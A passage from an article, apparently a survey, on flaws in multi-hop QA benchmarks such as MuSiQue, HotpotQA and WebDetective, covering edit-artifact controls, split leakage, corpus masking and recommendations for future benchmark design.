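| Broken swap | Shirley Temple | Clara Benson | broken |

A system that follows the chain should accept the consistent swap, since the two paragraphs still connect, and reject the broken one. A system that reacts to strange names will mark down both. Let W(x > y) be the share of questions for which the system scores version x above version y, with ties counted as half. Then:

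- ordinary score = W(original > broken)
- chain effect = W(consistent > broken) − 0.5
- edit effect = W(original > consistent) − 0.5

Each effect is zero if the system ignores the relevant change and 0.5 if it always responds to it. These are the results for four systems on 2,276 HotpotQA questions. The first two were trained on MuSiQue pairs, and the last two had no training for the task.

| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect |
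|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer of Qwen3.8-27B | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | 0.998 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 |

The probe has a nearly perfect ordinary score, far above Gemma's, but it responded mostly to the edit. Gemma responded little to the edit and more strongly to the break. On MuSiQue's test questions, the same kind of probe had an ordinary score of 0.970 and a chain effect of about zero.

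Han and colleagues then used two substitute names, so that every edited passage appeared once in an intact chain and once in a broken one. A scorer that judges passages separately gets zero on this test, and the maximum score is 0.5. All eleven systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484, so they did respond to whether the two passages matched. This doesn't show that they reasoned over the chain, because a program that only compares the name in the first passage with the title of the second also gets 0.5.

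#### Documents on both sides of the split

Han and colleagues also checked MuSiQue's training and validation sets for shared documents. The sets share only 196, but just 1,424 of the 2,417 validation questions (58.9%) use no document that also supports a training question.

This seems to contradict MuSiQue's precautions against leakage. One possible explanation is that MuSiQue's split separated paragraphs, so two paragraphs of the same Wikipedia article could end up on different sides of the split, whereas Han and colleagues grouped questions by document title. The results above suggest that the remaining overlap does much less harm than a random split would. Still, a model may have learned something about an article's subject from one paragraph that helps it with another.

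Grouping is easy to get wrong. In an early version, Han and colleagues grouped questions by the start of their identifiers, which turned out to encode only the number of hops. Correcting this lowered the AUC for replaced entities from 0.608 to 0.568.

#### The limits of the control

The ideal comparison would include an unedited broken chain, but breaking an intact chain requires an edit. Han and colleagues therefore can't split an ordinary score into a part due to the chain and a part due to the edit. The two effects they measure also depend on how the swaps are constructed. The consistent swap changes two passages and the broken swap changes one, which puts any system that counts edits at a disadvantage. When they changed two passages in both versions, the probe's chain effect on one set of MuSiQue questions rose from −0.205 to 0.180.

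Their results also varied by dataset. On MuSiQue, the untrained Qwen model responded more to the chain than to the edit, while the trained systems responded more to the edit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of the trained systems responded strongly to both. On the HotpotQA set, the only one with enough unrelated documents for a reliable estimate, the untrained model's advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

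Nobody checked by hand whether the edited passages read naturally. All the trained systems use one underlying model. The HotpotQA data are private, so other researchers can't repeat the most reliable part of the study. The way the software grouped questions for processing also changed some scores. It reversed the order of 17 of the 2,214 pairs for one model and moved one score by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1.

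The warning applies most directly to tests of whether evidence is complete. In a test that requires an answer, such as *CRiT-QA*, strange text doesn't reveal the answer by itself, but a model can use it to identify rewritten paragraphs. Identifying them helps less when the false chains are rewritten too.

### Hint-free questions in an open corpus

MuSiQue and HotpotQA give the system a short list of paragraphs. In an open corpus, the system has to search, and the wording of a question can guide that search. In October 2025, *Demystifying deep search* introduced WebDetective, a set of 200 questions designed to avoid giving this guidance.

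They distinguish two kinds of hint. Some questions spell out the path, as in one that asks for the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. Others describe the target through so many properties that only one person fits, which turns the task into filtering. The WebDetective version simply asks who Kane Cornes's father is. To make that a multi-hop question, the team changes the corpus:

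1. They start with a single-hop question about a Wikipedia article and delete the direct link from the article to the answer.
2. A program finds the shortest remaining path of links. Here it runs from Kane to Kane's brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and to Nicole's husband, Graham Cornes.
3. They take the sentence that supports each link and give the question to a large language model, Qwen3-235B. The model must fail without any text, succeed with all the sentences and fail again whenever one of them is missing.
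4. People check that the reasoning holds and that the question contains no hints.
5. In the searchable copy of Wikipedia, masking hides each entity on the path until the system has visited the page before it.

The masking prevents a system from searching directly for the last page, as it often can in an ordinary corpus. Of the 25 models from 2025 that the team tested, OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, answering 56.0% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 50.5%. GPT-5 had all the necessary facts, from its search or from memory, for 79.0% of the questions, so many of its errors came after the search. Accuracy alone would not have shown this. GPT-5 also rarely declined to answer when facts were missing.

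The design has weaknesses. Each question would take only one hop without the masking. The multi-hop path also doesn't always establish the direct fact, since the husband of a brother's stepmother is one's father only if the brothers have the same father. The check for memorized answers used only one model, and another may be able to answer questions about the Cornes family from memory. The scoring gives credit to systems that replace some of the search with recalled facts. That is reasonable for judging a search assistant, but a high score doesn't show that the system needed every hop.

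### Lessons for the next benchmark

The simplest check is to count, for each question type, how often the answer and the supporting facts fall in the first sentence of a paragraph. The types need separate counts because the effect can differ greatly between them. On the added-sentence test sets of Ho and colleagues, the reader model lost 28 points on comparison questions and under 2 on bridge questions. MuSiQue labels gold paragraphs but not sentences, so a model can't match its labels by picking first sentences, although the answers may still cluster near the top. Using text from the body of articles as well as their openings should spread the evidence without rewriting anything. Thorne and colleagues did this in their 2021 fact-checking dataset, whereas the older FEVER uses only introductions.

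A benchmark should come with scores for systems that can't do the task properly. Luo, Chen and Baral's first-sentence rule found a complete set of supporting facts more often than HotpotQA's official baseline, but the leaderboard didn't show this. *MuSiQue* has the right partial-input baselines, which are given only one paragraph, no question, or no paragraphs. Their scores belong next to that of a similar model given the full input, because a low one-paragraph score may only mean that the questions are hard.

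Evaluators should average scores over several paragraph orders, at least when systems reorder the context or the comparison is close. Zhang and colleagues found differences of about 8 points between regions of the context. Han and colleagues shuffled the passages and rescored them. For probes that read one summary of the whole context, the typical variation between orders was 42% to 53% of the average gap between complete and broken sets, compared with at most 17% for systems that compare the passages.

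Evaluations should report results for bridge and comparison questions separately, because an average can hide opposite results and the overall ranking of methods depends on the mix of questions. In *HopWeaver*'s tests, the retrieval method REPLUG had a lower F1 than plain retrieval on bridge questions (0.226 against 0.318) but a higher one on comparison questions (0.483 against 0.417). Another method, SuRe, did slightly better than plain retrieval on bridge questions (0.328) but much worse on comparison questions (0.265).

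Answerable and unanswerable contexts should come in pairs, with credit only for getting both right. A reader that finds a plausible answer in one paragraph then fails, as the drop from 35.7 to 2.3 on MuSiQue shows. Any benchmark with edited text also needs a control version that has about the same amount of editing but keeps the reasoning chain intact. A program should check every version, including the controls. Han and colleagues had to discard 125 of 463 candidates because their consistent swap had changed how many words a passage shared with the question.

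Finally, training and test questions should share no documents. Splitting MuSiQue at random raised scores more than any other change its makers tried, and it did so for systems that could not have reasoned over several paragraphs.

### Where the lessons conflict

The advice to pair contexts conflicts with the advice to avoid traces, because a builder has to alter an answerable context to get a matching unanswerable one. Deletion leaves a gap that simple features can detect, and replacement leaves a name that a language model can detect. Contexts in which a real search has missed a hop would contain no edits, but they would have no matching complete version. Until someone finds a better method, builders can at least use the edit-only control to measure the problem.

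It is hard to stop models from answering from memory while still asking natural questions. Invented names are the most effective way to keep a model from using what it learned in training, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic entities and planned chains do not cover the range of natural information needs. Such a benchmark is the better choice for supporting a claim about reasoning, but a developer who wants to know whether a search assistant will help its users has little reason to prefer questions about manuscripts that don't exist.

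Strict separation of documents shrinks the dataset. Requiring unrelated documents removes 993 of MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions before any other filter. The remaining questions may also be unusual, because this requirement drops the documents that many questions share. Han and colleagues likewise say that results on their own HotpotQA set may not hold for the whole benchmark.

The more closely a distractor resembles the evidence, the more likely it is to contain a second correct answer, and only careful checking can rule that out. Most of the human work goes into this checking. Counting positions and training partial-input baselines takes some computing time, and averaging over ten orders requires ten times as much computation for every evaluation. Checking chains by hand took the *Omanic* team about 300 hours for fewer than 1,000 questions, and new models will eventually learn the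 answers to those questions too.
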